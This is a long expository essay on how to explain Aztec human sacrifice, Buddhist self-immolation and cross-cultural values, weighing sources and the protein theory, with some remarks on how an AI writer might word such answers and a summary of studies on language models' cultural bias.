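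Catholic friars came next. The most important was Bernardino de Sahagún, a Franciscan who arrived in the 1520s and spent decades collecting accounts from Nahua elders, helped by young Nahuas whom the friars had taught to write. Their work, the Florentine Codex, has a Nahuatl text and a Spanish version, and the two don't always match. In the Spanish, merchants pamper their victims "so that their flesh would be tasty". Ortiz de Montellano found no such remark in the matching Nahuatl passage. Someone who had read only the Spanish would attribute a friar's addition to the Nahuas.

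This doesn't mean Sahagún invented the cannibalism. Elsewhere the Nahuatl text describes relatives eating a captive's flesh in a stew of dried maize, after setting aside a thigh for the ruler Moctezuma.

Nahuas also wrote histories in their own language that no friar had asked for. These are the best evidence of how they described themselves to each other, but they contain less about ritual than Sahagún's books.

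### Payments, eagles and sons

In Nahua myth, the present sun is the fifth. It began when a god threw himself into a fire, and other gods then died to set it moving. People therefore lived on what the gods had given up. One Nahuatl word for a sacrifice is *nextlahualli*, which translators usually render as "debt-payment". In *Cráneos de mujeres en el Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan* (2023), a bulletin from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH), the archaeologist Raúl Barrera similarly explains that the Mexica offered the sun the most precious thing a human being has, as food, so that it would go on rising.

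Penn Museum's *Food for the Gods* describes a vital force, usually spelled *tonalli*, of which nobles had more than commoners and great warriors more than ordinary soldiers. On this view, sacrifice was an exchange of that force, so a brave captive made a better offering than a feeble one.

The victim could also become a god for a while. The Nahuatl word is *ixiptla*, which INAH translates as "representation" and derives from words for skin and face. One young man lived as the god Tezcatlipoca before the Mexica killed him, and his appearance had to suit the role. If he grew fat, his keepers gave him salt water until he was slender again, which would be odd if the purpose was to eat him.

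The relationship between captor and captive is perhaps the hardest part for an outsider to guess. In the Nahuatl text that Harner quotes, a warrior says of the man he has captured, "He is as my beloved son," and the captive calls the warrior a beloved father. The warrior gives the body to his family but eats none of it, asking, "Shall I, then, eat my own flesh?" The warrior's relatives weep as they greet him at the feast, because he may well die the same way. The priests call the captives' hearts "precious eagle-cactus fruit".

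These are the Mexica's own terms, but they come to us through people whom friars had trained, some 40 years after the last public sacrifice. Friars preached about debts to God, and Christian Nahuas later used *ixiptla* for images of saints, so a convert explaining the old religion would have had both the Christian and the older meanings in mind. The anthropologist Ulrich Köhler argued in 2001 that "debt-payment" goes back to a misunderstood Spanish expression. If he is right, *nextlahualli* may mean only "payment", and people can also pay in advance for rain they hope to get. An AI that uses "debt-payment" should say that specialists dispute this translation.

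The terms also come from the captors' side, because Sahagún's informants were mostly men of good family whose fathers would have taken captives. A captive was supposed to call his captor "father", but we don't know whether he meant it. The Florentine Codex also mentions that the Mexica dragged captives who fainted on the way to the stone.

### The protein theory

Harner thought religion could not be the whole explanation, because that left unexplained why this religion arose in this place. His own explanation begins with ancient hunters, who wiped out the large plant-eating mammals that later Mexicans might have domesticated. The Inca of Peru had llamas and guinea pigs, while the Mexica had turkeys and dogs, which eat meat themselves. As the population grew, wild game ran out too.

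Maize and beans together supply all the essential amino acids, the components of protein that the body can't make. But people have to eat plenty of both at about the same time, and Harner argued that frequent crop failures made it impossible to rely on doing so. He concluded that the Mexica practised large-scale cannibalism "disguised as sacrifice". Only the upper class, about a quarter of the city, could eat human flesh, and commoners fought for the chance to join that class.

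Marvin Harris adopted the theory in his book *Cannibals and Kings* (1977). Two years later, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he defended a more careful version of it. He argued that many small societies had eaten prisoners of war, but as they grew into states they found it more useful to tax their enemies than to eat them. Rulers elsewhere gave out beef or mutton at feasts to reward loyal soldiers, but the Mexica state had no such animals, so Harris thought it kept the older custom and expanded it. He wanted to explain why the Mexica, in his view, sacrificed and ate more people than anyone else.

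The theory is etic, in Harris's sense, so it had to fit what an observer can establish about the Mexica's food, whether or not the Mexica agreed with it.

### Why the arithmetic of meat fails

Ortiz de Montellano first examined the city's diet. Subject peoples sent maize, beans, chia and amaranth as tribute. A daily ration of 400 grams of maize and 100 grams of each of the others contains 78 grams of protein, compared with the 45 grams in the United Nations recommendation he used. He estimated that the tribute could feed between 60,000 and 150,000 people, and that the *chinampas*, very productive gardens built of mud in the lakes, could feed another 180,000. The city had about 300,000 inhabitants, who also ate fish, waterfowl, insects and many other foods.

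This is the weaker part of his case. Experts convert the old Spanish measures into amounts that differ almost threefold, and he had to assume that the palace shared out the grain. Even a supply that is adequate on average can fail for a year or two.

His calculation of the meat is much harder to answer, because he used the numbers that Harner had published. It goes like this:

- A victim weighs 60 kilograms, of which 60 percent is usable meat. The meat is 16 percent protein, and people digest 90 percent of that. One body therefore yields 5.18 kilograms of protein.
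- The Mexica ate mainly the arms and legs, about 35 percent of the body, which yield 1.81 kilograms.
- If 75,000 privileged people shared the limbs of 15,000 victims a year, they got 2.3 percent of the protein they needed.

Eating the whole body would have raised this to 6.5 percent, which some anthropologists would count as significant, but Harner himself wrote that the torsos went to the animals in the royal zoo. For central Mexico as a whole, the limbs would have met less than 0.5 percent of the upper class's needs, and the other three-quarters of the population, whose diet was poorer, got none.

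The timing doesn't fit a food shortage either. Ortiz de Montellano compared the ritual calendar with the farming year and found that the most victims died in November and December, in the middle of the maize harvest. Food was scarcest in July and August. At one festival in that season, the Mexica killed nobody and offered the gods flowers and birds. He suggests that the big sacrifices were a form of thanksgiving. This is plausible, but harvest feasts don't rule out Harris's political version, since a ruler can reward his soldiers at any time of year.

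Famines are a better test of whether hungry Mexica turned to human flesh. In the worst famine, in the early 1450s, chroniclers complained that the dead lay unburied and wild animals ate them. During the siege of 1521, people in the city ate bark while corpses lay around them. If the Mexica had eaten people to relieve hunger, they would surely have done so at these times.

Ortiz de Montellano also offers a simpler motive for the soldiers, who gained wealth, office and the right to fine clothes by capturing enemies. He overstates the case when he writes that noble rank was not hereditary. It largely was, but taking captives was the main way for a commoner to rise.

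### Sahlins, Harris and the people who were eaten

In *Cultura, proteínas, beneficios* (1978), the Spanish version of his review of Harris's book, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins makes a different objection, that the theory leaves nearly everything about the rites unexplained. The Mexica fasted, bled themselves, climbed mountains, staged mock battles and wore costumes in which every ornament had a meaning. At some festivals they made gods out of seed dough, "killed" them, carved them up and ate them. A need for meat can't explain this ritual, which makes sense if the purpose was to eat a god. Sahlins argues that the human victim had also become a god, through a series of rites that joined him first to his captor and then to the deity.

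He also checked the costs, using Sahagún's description of a merchants' festival. Each merchant bought one to four slaves to sacrifice, at 30 or 40 cloaks apiece. At the feasts before the sacrifice, each merchant also gave away 800 to 1,200 cloaks and served 80 to 100 turkeys and 20 to 40 dogs. The guests at the last feast got a little human flesh on top of their maize, so a merchant who wanted meat would have done better to keep his turkeys.

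Harris's reply in The New York Review of Books is angry and partly right. Sahlins had called the rite the highest form of communion. Harris answered that this was true "for the eaters but not the eaten", and that anthropologists must be free to disbelieve a ruling class's explanation of why it eats people. Sahlins responded that, even on Harris's assumptions, the arms and legs gave each privileged person about one gram of protein a day, compared with more than six grams in an ounce of hamburger.

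The extra gram of protein a day went to the nobles, who already ate turkey and venison. Spread over the whole valley, the flesh of 20,000 victims a year would have added 0.06 grams a day to the two or three grams of animal protein that Harris had estimated the average inhabitant got.

So the protein theory fails as an etic theory, judged by quantities that Harris himself accepted. His comparison of cattle in different parts of India holds up much better under this kind of check. His principle also holds up. The Mexica's belief that they were feeding the sun explains why sacrifice made sense to them, but not why they killed more people in 1500 than in 1400. Sahlins suggested that the killing increased because each ruler had to outdo his predecessors, an explanation that is at least as much about power as about the sun.

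Sahlins also made a mistake by relying on the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. The story fit his argument that the Mexica saw enemies as half divine, but the historian Camilla Townsend argued in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that it developed after the conquest. A detailed account of a practice in the culture's own terms also needs checking, and it is harder to check than a claim about protein intake.

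### Fourteen deaths a minute

In 1487 the Mexica dedicated a new stage of their main pyramid, the Templo Mayor, and sacrificed captives there for four days. Harner lists the chroniclers' victim counts: 20,000 in one codex, 72,344 in Torquemada, and 80,400 in Durán and two others.

Killing 80,400 people in four days would mean 14 deaths a minute, day and night. In the Florentine Codex, six priests take hold of each victim, stretch him over a stone and cut out his heart. Four such teams working from dawn to dusk, at two minutes per victim, would have killed fewer than 6,000 people in four days. The lower figure of 20,000 would mean one death every 17 seconds, day and night. Many teams, or very quick ones, might have managed that, but the bare possibility is a poor reason to believe the figure.

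The Mexica counted in twenties, four hundreds and eight thousands. According to the Florentine Codex, their generals reported prisoners in groups of 400. The figure of 80,400 is exactly 201 of these groups, or ten eight-thousands and one four-hundred, and 20,000 is exactly 50. These figures look precise in our numerals but may have been round numbers to the people who first gave them.

The conquerors' skull counts have a similar problem. The Mexica displayed victims' heads on the Huei Tzompantli, a great rack near the Templo Mayor. The conquistador Andrés de Tapia described 60 or 70 tall beams joined by poles, with five skulls on each pole. He and a companion counted the poles, multiplied by five and got 136,000 skulls, which Harris called "a precise count".

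The rack would have required 27,200 poles. Seventy beams in a row have 69 gaps, so each gap would have held about 394 poles, one above another. If each skull took up 20 centimetres of height, the rack would have been nearly 80 metres tall, compared with probably about 45 metres for the pyramid beside it.

Estimates by modern scholars can fail in the same way. The historian Woodrow Borah told Harner that 250,000 people a year were sacrificed in central Mexico, and that this was consistent with thousands of temples each sacrificing 1,000 to 3,000 people a year. But even 2,000 temples with 1,000 victims each would mean two million deaths a year, eight times his total. A model can do this simple multiplication before it repeats the estimate.

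### The skulls under Guatemala Street

Because the conquerors exaggerated, some scholars overcorrected and, according to UNAM Global, began to wonder whether the great skull rack had ever existed. The ethnologist Peter Hassler argued in 1992 that nobody had proved the Aztecs practised institutional human sacrifice.

In 2015, archaeologists digging under a building at 24 Guatemala Street in Mexico City found the rack's remains and, beside it, a round tower built of human skulls and mortar. INAH had identified 655 skulls by February 2023. INAH's *A 10 años del hallazgo del Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan* (2025) also reports about 11,000 fragments. Most of the adult skulls have holes through the sides, where a pole held them on the rack before the builders moved them to the tower. The magazine Archaeology (2020) dates three phases of the tower to between 1486 and 1502, so the Mexica were building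 it around the time of the famous dedication.

Tapia had described towers like this one, made of mortar and skulls with bared teeth, at each end of the rack. He was right about the structure but badly wrong about the number of skulls. A source that has been caught exaggerating may still be the best description available.

The find confirms that the Mexica displayed the heads of sacrificed people in large numbers. The total can't be counted because the Spanish tore down the rack and much of the site lies under other buildings, but the rack's size limits how many skulls it could hold. In 2018 the excavators estimated that it was about 35 metres long, 12 to 14 metres wide, and perhaps five metres high. With Tapia's spacing, one row of posts that long and high would hold about 5,500 skulls. A rack of 136,000 skulls would need 25 rows and more than a thousand posts, but Tapia saw only 60 or 70.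 An AI that has to give a number can say that the rack probably held thousands of skulls and that nobody knows how many people were sacrificed in a typical year.

The bones also showed that the victims included women and children. WGBH's *Aztec tower of skulls reveals women children were sacrificed* (2017) quotes Rodrigo Bolaños, a biological anthropologist on the project, as saying, "We were expecting just men." Yet Sahagún's books describe the sacrifice of women at several festivals, and Cortés had mentioned women and children in 1519. The finding therefore conflicted more with expectations about this monument than with the texts.

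In 2023 INAH reported that 60 percent of the 655 skulls were male, 38 percent were female and 2 percent were children's, and that nearly all the adults had been healthy and averaged 25 to 35 years old. The latest figures come from a closer study of 214 skulls. El Economista's *Hallazgos en Huei Tzompantli revelan presencia de posibles mujeres guerreras* (2026) reports that 99 were men's and 80 were women's, and that the researchers could not determine the sex of the other 35. If men and women were equally common, a sample of 179 would be at least this uneven about one time in six, so the true proportions among the adults could easily be equal. The researchers judged sex from the shape of the bones, so DNA tests may change some of the results.

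Specialists disagree about why so many women were there, and they can't yet tell from the skulls which explanation is right. Barrera suggested in 2023 that the women stood for Coyolxauhqui, a goddess whom the war god Huitzilopochtli killed and dismembered. At a public talk that El Economista reported in November 2026, his colleague Lorena Vázquez Vallín proposed that some were fighters whom the Mexica captured in battle. According to one of the conquerors, women took up arms during the siege of 1521. But you would also expect nearly equal numbers of men and women if an army marched everyone out of a defeated town, or if merchants bought slaves of both sexes.

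We also don't know where the people in the tower came from. The team has sent samples from 83 skulls to the University of Georgia. Chemical traces in the first molar, which forms in early childhood, should indicate where each person grew up. INAH had no results to report in August 2025.

Better information is available about the people the Mexica buried in offerings at the Templo Mayor. INAH (2025) reports that some belonged to the local population, some had come to Tenochtitlan as children and others had arrived shortly before they died. In a more recent bulletin, INAH says it will release further data on these remains. The claim that "the Aztecs sacrificed foreign prisoners of war" is therefore true of many victims but not all, since some had spent most of their lives in the city.

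### What Nahuas wrote for each other

Camilla Townsend's *Fifth Sun* (2019) is a history of the Mexica based mainly on annals in Nahuatl. Nahuas had long kept year-by-year histories, which they recited with the help of painted books. After the conquest, young men who had learned the alphabet from friars used it to write these histories down for their own families and towns.

The Mexica wrote about migrations, marriages, wars and quarrels over who would rule next. They didn't call themselves Aztecs. A man belonged to his *altepetl*, or city-state, and might hate the one across the lake. Townsend thinks they would not have recognised themselves in modern books and films, which portray them mainly in connection with human sacrifice.

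She doesn't deny the sacrifices. In her account, the Mexica killed few captives while they were a minor power and many more once they had an empire, partly to frighten people they wanted to keep obedient. This etic explanation fits the growth in numbers better than the protein explanation does, and it also fits the skull rack, which was built to be seen.

The annals are also biased, because the annalists were Christians, or the children of Christians, and had good reason to pass over what the friars found most horrible. Their relative silence about sacrifice therefore doesn't show that it was rare. The annals are better evidence of what else people cared about.

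One story in them does concern a victim. In 1299, when the Mexica were still poor wanderers, the people of Culhuacan defeated them and captured their chief and his daughter Chimalxochitl, or Shield Flower. She called for the chalk and feathers that a sacrificial victim wore, and told her captors that her people's descendants would be great warriors. Later storytellers, who knew that her prediction had come true, probably invented her words. But they were Nahuas telling other Nahuas how a person ought to face this death, and they told the story from the captive's point of view.

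## Self-immolation in Buddhist traditions

On 11 June 1963 an elderly monk named Thich Quang Duc died by self-immolation at a crossroads in Saigon. South Vietnam's Catholic president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had been persecuting Buddhists, and the monks had invited American journalists to watch. A photograph of his death appeared around the world, usually with a caption calling it a protest suicide.

"Suicide" and "protest" in that caption are both an outsider's words. Almost no Indian widows left accounts of their reasons, but the Vietnamese monks left letters, and people who had known them explained their deaths in print. The best-known explanation rejects both words.

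### A letter to Martin Luther King

Thich Nhat Hanh, a Vietnamese Zen monk who had lived with Quang Duc for nearly a year, wrote to Martin Luther King on 1 June 1965. In the letter, printed in Nhat Hanh's *Vietnam* (1967), he says that Western Christians find the self-immolations hard to understand. He writes that the press spoke of suicide, but that "in the essence, it is not", and that it is "not even a protest".

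Nhat Hanh writes that Buddhists regard suicide as a very serious crime and that it has three causes: a lack of courage to live, the loss of all hope, or a desire not to exist. He argues that none of these applied to the monks, who were brave and hopeful and wanted to help others. They meant to alarm people, to move the hearts of their oppressors and to draw the world's attention to Vietnamese suffering. He says that speaking while in great pain shows that the speaker is sincere, and compares the monks' deaths to ordination, at which a new monk accepts small burns while taking his vows. He also mentions a story in which the Buddha, in an earlier life, gives his body to a starving lioness so that she will not eat her cubs.

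A reader who would never do such a thing can follow these reasons, but one step in the argument is weak. Nhat Hanh says the monk aims to express his will, not to die, and that being hurt and being killed differ only in degree. For almost everyone else, including the monk's family and friends, that difference matters most. Nhat Hanh's list of causes is also unfair to other people who kill themselves, many of whom are ill or in pain and do not lack courage.

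Nhat Hanh was urging King to speak out against the war, so he had reason to present the dead as favourably as he could. He later dropped one of his two denials. In *They call you a Bodhisattva*, an excerpt from a 2016 book, he recalls telling King why some Vietnamese had immolated themselves "in protest against the war", though he still says it was not suicide but an act of love. He may have meant in 1965 that it was not *merely* a protest. The letter alone is not enough to conclude that Buddhists reject the word "protest", because it reflects one man's choice of words in one year.

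### "Abandoning the body" in China

Every day, Quang Duc chanted the Lotus Sutra, a scripture revered across East Asia. It tells of the Medicine King, a bodhisattva (someone on the path to becoming a buddha who helps others along it), who burns his own body as an offering to a buddha's relics.

*Multiple Meanings of Buddhist Self-Immolation in China* (Benn, 2012) describes what is probably the earliest recorded case of a Chinese monk who followed this example. In 396 a monk named Fayu told the local ruler what he intended to do. The ruler answered that there were many ways of entering the path and that he would be happier if Fayu thought again. Fayu, who was 45, went ahead, and the people who watched were "full of grief and admiration".

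Fayu died as an act of worship, not protest, and he had told the ruler out of courtesy. In later stories, some self-immolators protect monasteries from persecution or end wars, so political purposes are not entirely new. But an AI that calls Quang Duc's death "an ancient Buddhist form of protest" merges an old devotional practice with a mostly modern use of it.

Chinese authors had no special category for death by fire, and their usual terms for it mean "abandoning the body" or "letting go of the body". The word for body can also mean the self, and one of these terms could simply mean becoming a monk. The pious Emperor Wu of Liang, who died in 549, abandoned his body several times by giving himself to the monasteries as a slave, and his ministers then had to buy him back. The English word "self-immolation" isn't neutral either, because it comes from the Latin for making a sacrifice.

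The sixth-century monk Huijiao sorted the subjects of *The Biographies of Eminent Monks* into ten categories, one of them for self-immolators. It comes right after the category for experts on the Vinaya, the code of monastic discipline, which forbids suicide. Benn says that Buddhist authors never found a simple way to reconcile self-immolation with this ban. He thinks the compilers of such collections largely made self-immolation into a single practice by putting very different acts under one heading.

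Benn has found several hundred accounts of people who gave up their bodies in some way, not all of whom died. He concludes that this was a respected path to buddhahood and not the deviant behaviour of a few depressed people. He makes a good case that the tradition accepted the practice. But most of his evidence comes from biographies meant to honour their subjects, often based on funeral inscriptions by prominent men. Such biographies would be unlikely to mention a monk's despair. Several hundred people in sixteen centuries is also a very small number.

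### The pilgrim who said it was wrong

The monk Yijing spent years in India and Southeast Asia studying how Buddhists there lived. The report he sent back to China in 692 ends with a long attack on burning the body. *Where text meets flesh* (Benn, 1998) summarises his arguments. Yijing argued that a human birth is hard to attain, so nobody should give it up before they have properly begun to study. The Vinaya forbids suicide, and the Buddha called people who killed themselves in his own time heretics. The bodhisattvas who sacrifice themselves in scripture are not monks, so monks, who have taken stricter vows, cannot use them as an excuse. Yijing's teachers, whom he considered wise and good, had also told him that burning the body was wrong. He thought that people who copied such an act committed a graver offence than the person they copied.

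The *Shouleng'yan jing* purports to be a translation of an Indian text, made in 705, but scholars agree that it is Chinese. In it, the Buddha promises great spiritual rewards to a monk who burns his body, or even a small part of it. The passage appears in the middle of a discussion of monastic discipline, where an expert on the Vinaya would be sure to look. The section contradicts Yijing on self-immolation and also on whether monks may wear silk and eat meat. Benn infers that its author was replying to Yijing, which is plausible but unproven.

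The argument continued for centuries. In 955 an emperor banned laypeople and monks from burning themselves, citing the Vinaya, while Yanshou, an eminent monk of the same period, wrote in defence of the practice. In the eleventh century the monk Congyi dismissed Yijing, saying he had presumably not read *The Book of Brahma's Net*, which says that monks should make such offerings. That book was also written in China, in the fifth century, whereas Yijing had gone to India to check.

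Nhat Hanh compares self-immolation to the burns monks receive at ordination, which he describes as a custom of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch to which most East Asian Buddhists belong. The earliest record Benn found of these burns is from China, in about 1280, and Japanese monks have never had them, although they take the same vows. Nhat Hanh was no doubt sincere, as Japanese pilots were about the samurai code, but his description does not apply to all Mahayana monks.

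Buddhists have disagreed about self-immolation for more than 1,300 years. Claims such as "Buddhists do not regard this as suicide" and "Buddhism forbids it" are wrong unless the writer says which Buddhists hold that view.

### Protest deaths around the world

In *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012*, the Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs approaches the subject from outside. He uses the term "suicide protest", which combines the two words Nhat Hanh rejected, and defines it by four conditions. The person intentionally kills themselves or does something likely to kill them. They don't intend to hurt anyone else or damage property, which rules out the kamikaze pilots. The act is public, or comes with a written statement addressed to the public or to political figures. It is for a collective cause, not a personal or family grievance. Fayu would not count because he had no such cause.

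Biggs searched two newspapers and three news agencies, read widely in other sources, and found 569 people who met these conditions between 1919 and 2012. About a quarter were Buddhists, nearly all of them Vietnamese or Tibetan. Almost three-quarters had no apparent religious affiliation, and six were Christians. By far the largest wave came in India in 1990, when more than a hundred students took part in a campaign against reserving more state jobs and university places for lower castes.

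Buddhist scripture can't explain the self-immolations of the Indian students. Biggs finds that such protests are less likely in countries with a Christian or Muslim heritage, and most likely under governments that are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. But he thinks they spread mainly through imitation. The yearly rate from 1963 to 1970 was 17 times the rate from 1919 to 1962, or eight times excluding South Vietnam. In *How Repertoires Evolve*, Biggs argues that almost all later cases go back, directly or indirectly, to Quang Duc's death. The size of the increase is uncertain, since editors who had seen the photograph were probably more likely to report later cases, but better reporting alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise.

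The worldwide total is much less certain. Biggs's *Dying for a cause—alone?* estimates several hundred people since 1963, "perhaps as many as 3,000". In an article on Tibet, Dorjee and French-Griette (2022) cite his figure as "some 3,000". A model that has read both should present 3,000 as a possible maximum, as Biggs does.

### Tibetans since 2009

The largest recent series of cases is Tibetan. International Campaign for Tibet's *ICT mourns passing of Tibet activist Lobga Rangzen following first Tibetan self-immolation*, a statement from July 2026, counts 159 Tibetans who self-immolated inside Tibet between 2009 and 2022 and 11 in exile. The Tibetan government in exile counts at least 157 inside Tibet. The same group's *2009-2019 Self-immolations in Tibet* (2019) lists 86 for 2012, more than half of the cases. The most recent of the 11 in exile was Lobga Rangzen, a 52-year-old activist who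 died outside the United Nations headquarters in New York on 2 July 2026.

*Tibetan Self-Immolation* (2012), a report by the U.S. Congressional-Executive Commission on China, listed 46 cases by August 2012, 37 of them reportedly fatal. The commission left out a woman who had protested when the government took her family's property, because it did not consider her protest political or religious. Biggs's definition would probably exclude her too. But she might have considered the loss of her property to the state a political matter.

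Outsiders' first reactions to the death in New York did little to explain it. Bhuchung Tsering recalls in *Latest self-immolation and the future of the Tibetan struggle* (International Campaign for Tibet, 2026) that the *New York Post* at first called Rangzen a "lunatic" in its headline. A United Nations spokesman said it was hard to imagine what would drive a person to do that. Yet Rangzen had posted a video of more than six minutes giving his reasons. He spoke about Tibet's lost independence and the need for exiles to unite, said he was not acting out of sadness, and did not mention the Lotus Sutra.

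Tibetans have described these acts in several ways. Tsering sees "courage of conviction" in them. Kirti Rinpoche, the abbot of a monastery in the region where most of the cases inside Tibet occurred, told an American congressional commission in 2011 that they were pus from a wound that Chinese rule had inflicted on three generations. He was describing them as a symptom, neither heroic nor mad. The president of the International Campaign for Tibet spoke of Rangzen's "profound despair" in the same statement that included Rangzen's denial that he was sad. Rangzen is the best source for the reasons he wanted to give, but people who intend to die don't always tell others how they feel.

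Penpa Tsering, the elected leader of the exile government, honoured Rangzen's devotion but said human life is precious and urged Tibetans to cherish theirs. The Dalai Lama told the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* in 2012 that he preferred to stay neutral, because the Chinese government would blame him if he said anything positive, and he would hurt the families if he said anything negative. According to one report that Biggs cites, the first Tibetan to self-immolate inside Tibet, who survived, said on local television that he regretted it. Because the state controls television there, his statement is poor evidence of whether he did.

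### Do believers have to agree?

Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of Islam, argued in *Comparative Religion* (1959) that a statement about a religion is valid only if its believers can acknowledge it, which gives them a veto over what outsiders write. Muslims, for example, must be able to say "amen" to what he writes about Islam as a living faith.

Smith applies the rule only to what a religion means to the people who hold it. He accepts that an outsider can discover external facts that believers don't know or won't admit, and that believers speak with authority only about the present. He also doesn't think their approval makes a statement true, since a writer can win approval by flattering them.

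Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago, took nearly the opposite position in the 1990s. In *Theses on Method*, Lincoln (2005) doesn't mention Smith, but he writes that anyone who lets the people they study define the terms in which they will be understood has stopped being a scholar. Such a person may be a respectable "friend and advocate" or a less respectable "cheerleader". Lincoln calls reverence a religious virtue, not a scholarly one, and wants scholars to ask of any religious statement who is speaking, to whom, and who gains if the audience believes it.

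If an AI writes "Quang Duc's death was a suicide" to describe what the death meant to Buddhists, the sentence fails Smith's test, because Nhat Hanh could not have agreed with it. But "Quang Duc's death was not a suicide" may fail too, because a Buddhist who reasons as Yijing did would reject it. Smith could set aside Yijing himself, who died in 713, but he doesn't explain how many living believers must agree or what a writer should do when they don't. His rule is easiest to use when insiders are unanimous, which they seldom are about a contested moral practice.

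Lincoln's rule would allow the word "suicide" whatever Nhat Hanh thought of it. It would also raise useful questions about Nhat Hanh's letter, since he was a learned monk writing to a famous American whose help he wanted. Lincoln warns against mistaking the views of a group's dominant members for those of the whole group, and Nhat Hanh does write of "the Buddhist belief" as if there were only one. But "suicide" may still be a poor choice. Lincoln wants scholars to scrutinize their own language just as closely, and the word's history in Christian moral teaching and in medicine means that it suggests sin or illness to many English speakers. Biggs's definition leaves out those associations, but newspaper readers who have never seen the definition will still make them.

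Calling the death a suicide can make three claims at once: that Quang Duc knew his act would kill him, that he was in despair, and that he did wrong. An observer can establish the first, and Nhat Hanh doesn't dispute it. The second is about Quang Duc's state of mind, and the friend who had lived with him denied it. Smith's rule is a sensible check on the second claim, and Lincoln is right that believers have no veto over the first. Neither rule can settle the third, which is a moral question. Words such as "martyr" and "sacrifice" also combine several claims, but favourable ones.

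The choice of word can have serious consequences. In January 2001, several followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government had banned, set themselves alight in Beijing. The movement's leaders in exile denied any connection. Biggs describes how state media presented the event as the suicide of cult members rather than a political protest, and showed footage of it for weeks. Public opinion turned against the movement, and the government greatly increased its repression.

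To avoid ruling on whether Quang Duc's death was suicide, an AI can usually write that he "died by self-immolation" and then say who called it suicide, who denied it, and why. When it reports Biggs's figures, it can use "suicide protest" and give his definition.

### Explaining the death without recommending it

Some people who ask about Quang Duc may be thinking about ending their own lives. Biggs concludes that when others approve of such a death, it becomes a model to follow, and Yijing had a similar worry. OpenAI's rule on self-harm instructions would require an AI to leave out the method, but that doesn't remove the danger of imitation.

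The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method of a suicide or present suicide as a constructive solution to a problem. Nhat Hanh told King that the monk's death was "an act of construction". A full explanation has to include that belief, because it is a large part of why a compassionate man defended these deaths. It should attribute the belief to him and present other Buddhists' objections alongside it. It should leave out his contrast between brave monks and people who lack the courage to live, which could hurt a reader in despair and adds little to the explanation.

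It also helps to describe the political results accurately. Diem's government fell in the November after Quang Duc's death, and people often say the death brought it down. Biggs attributes the fall to an unusual situation. South Vietnam depended on the United States, which instigated the coup, and Diem had made matters worse by defying American orders. When the Buddhist movement later turned against the war, the Americans were hostile to it, and more self-immolations did not stop the fighting. No foreign government has the power over China that the United States had over South Vietnam, and the Chinese authorities have tightened their control of Tibet since 2009.

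A short answer might read:

Thich Quang Duc, a senior Vietnamese monk, died by self-immolation in 1963 to draw attention to the persecution of Buddhists in South Vietnam. The government fell five months later in a coup that the United States supported. Later self-immolations did not end the Vietnam War. Thich Quang Duc's friend Thich Nhat Hanh said his death was an act of compassion and not suicide. Other Buddhists have condemned self-immolation since at least the seventh century, because their monastic rules forbid suicide and they consider a human life too precious to give up.

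The answer leaves out the photograph and how calm the monk looked because these details, though they are what most people remember, don't explain why he did it.

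## Do models know what people elsewhere value?

Researchers have surveyed many thousands of living people about their values and then asked models to predict the answers. We can't survey the Mexica of 1487, so we can't check a model's claims about their beliefs this way. But if a model is bad at predicting what Moroccans value today, its confident claims about what the Mexica believed deserve some suspicion too.

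### Guessing the answers of 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by the psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The study used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated moral statements from one to five, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, an article for the news site PsyPost. The statements measure six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

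They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times how the average person in each country would answer each question. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

The models guessed too high for Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and too low for non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models guessed too low on equality and purity almost everywhere.

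English prompts might have caused this, so the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models' guesses for non-Western populations were still too low. The team found the same pattern in a 63-country comparison using a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, such as helping family and returning favours.

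UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes Zewail saying that models portray these nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". A model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about right and wrong may explain a Moroccan custom as the result of fear or ignorance when the people who follow it are acting on principle. The study didn't test explanations, though.

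Another possible explanation for the low guesses is that people in some countries choose the top of a rating scale more readily than people in others, whatever the question. A model that guesses too low for Nigeria may be wrong about how Nigerians fill in questionnaires rather than about what they value, though it has still failed at the task of predicting their answers. The participants also answered online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours.

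The six values are themselves an observer's categories, and psychologists have had trouble applying them across cultures. A review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), finds little evidence that an older questionnaire measuring five values works outside the West. The newer questionnaire, which measures six, has done better in a study of 19 countries.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave that newer questionnaire to open models and told them to answer as people from 19 different cultures. Mistral 7B's answers differed reliably between cultures on only two of the 36 questions, while Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34. Larger models weren't consistently better. The large Mistral came much closer to the human answers than the small one, but the large Qwen did worse than the small one. On average, the models did worst on Japan. The error sizes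 are hard to interpret because one reported gap for Japan is 4.3 points, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart.

### Newer models still make societies too alike

Most of those models are now old. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They compared the models' estimates with ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. These norms are manners more than morals, but estimating them correctly requires the same kind of knowledge.

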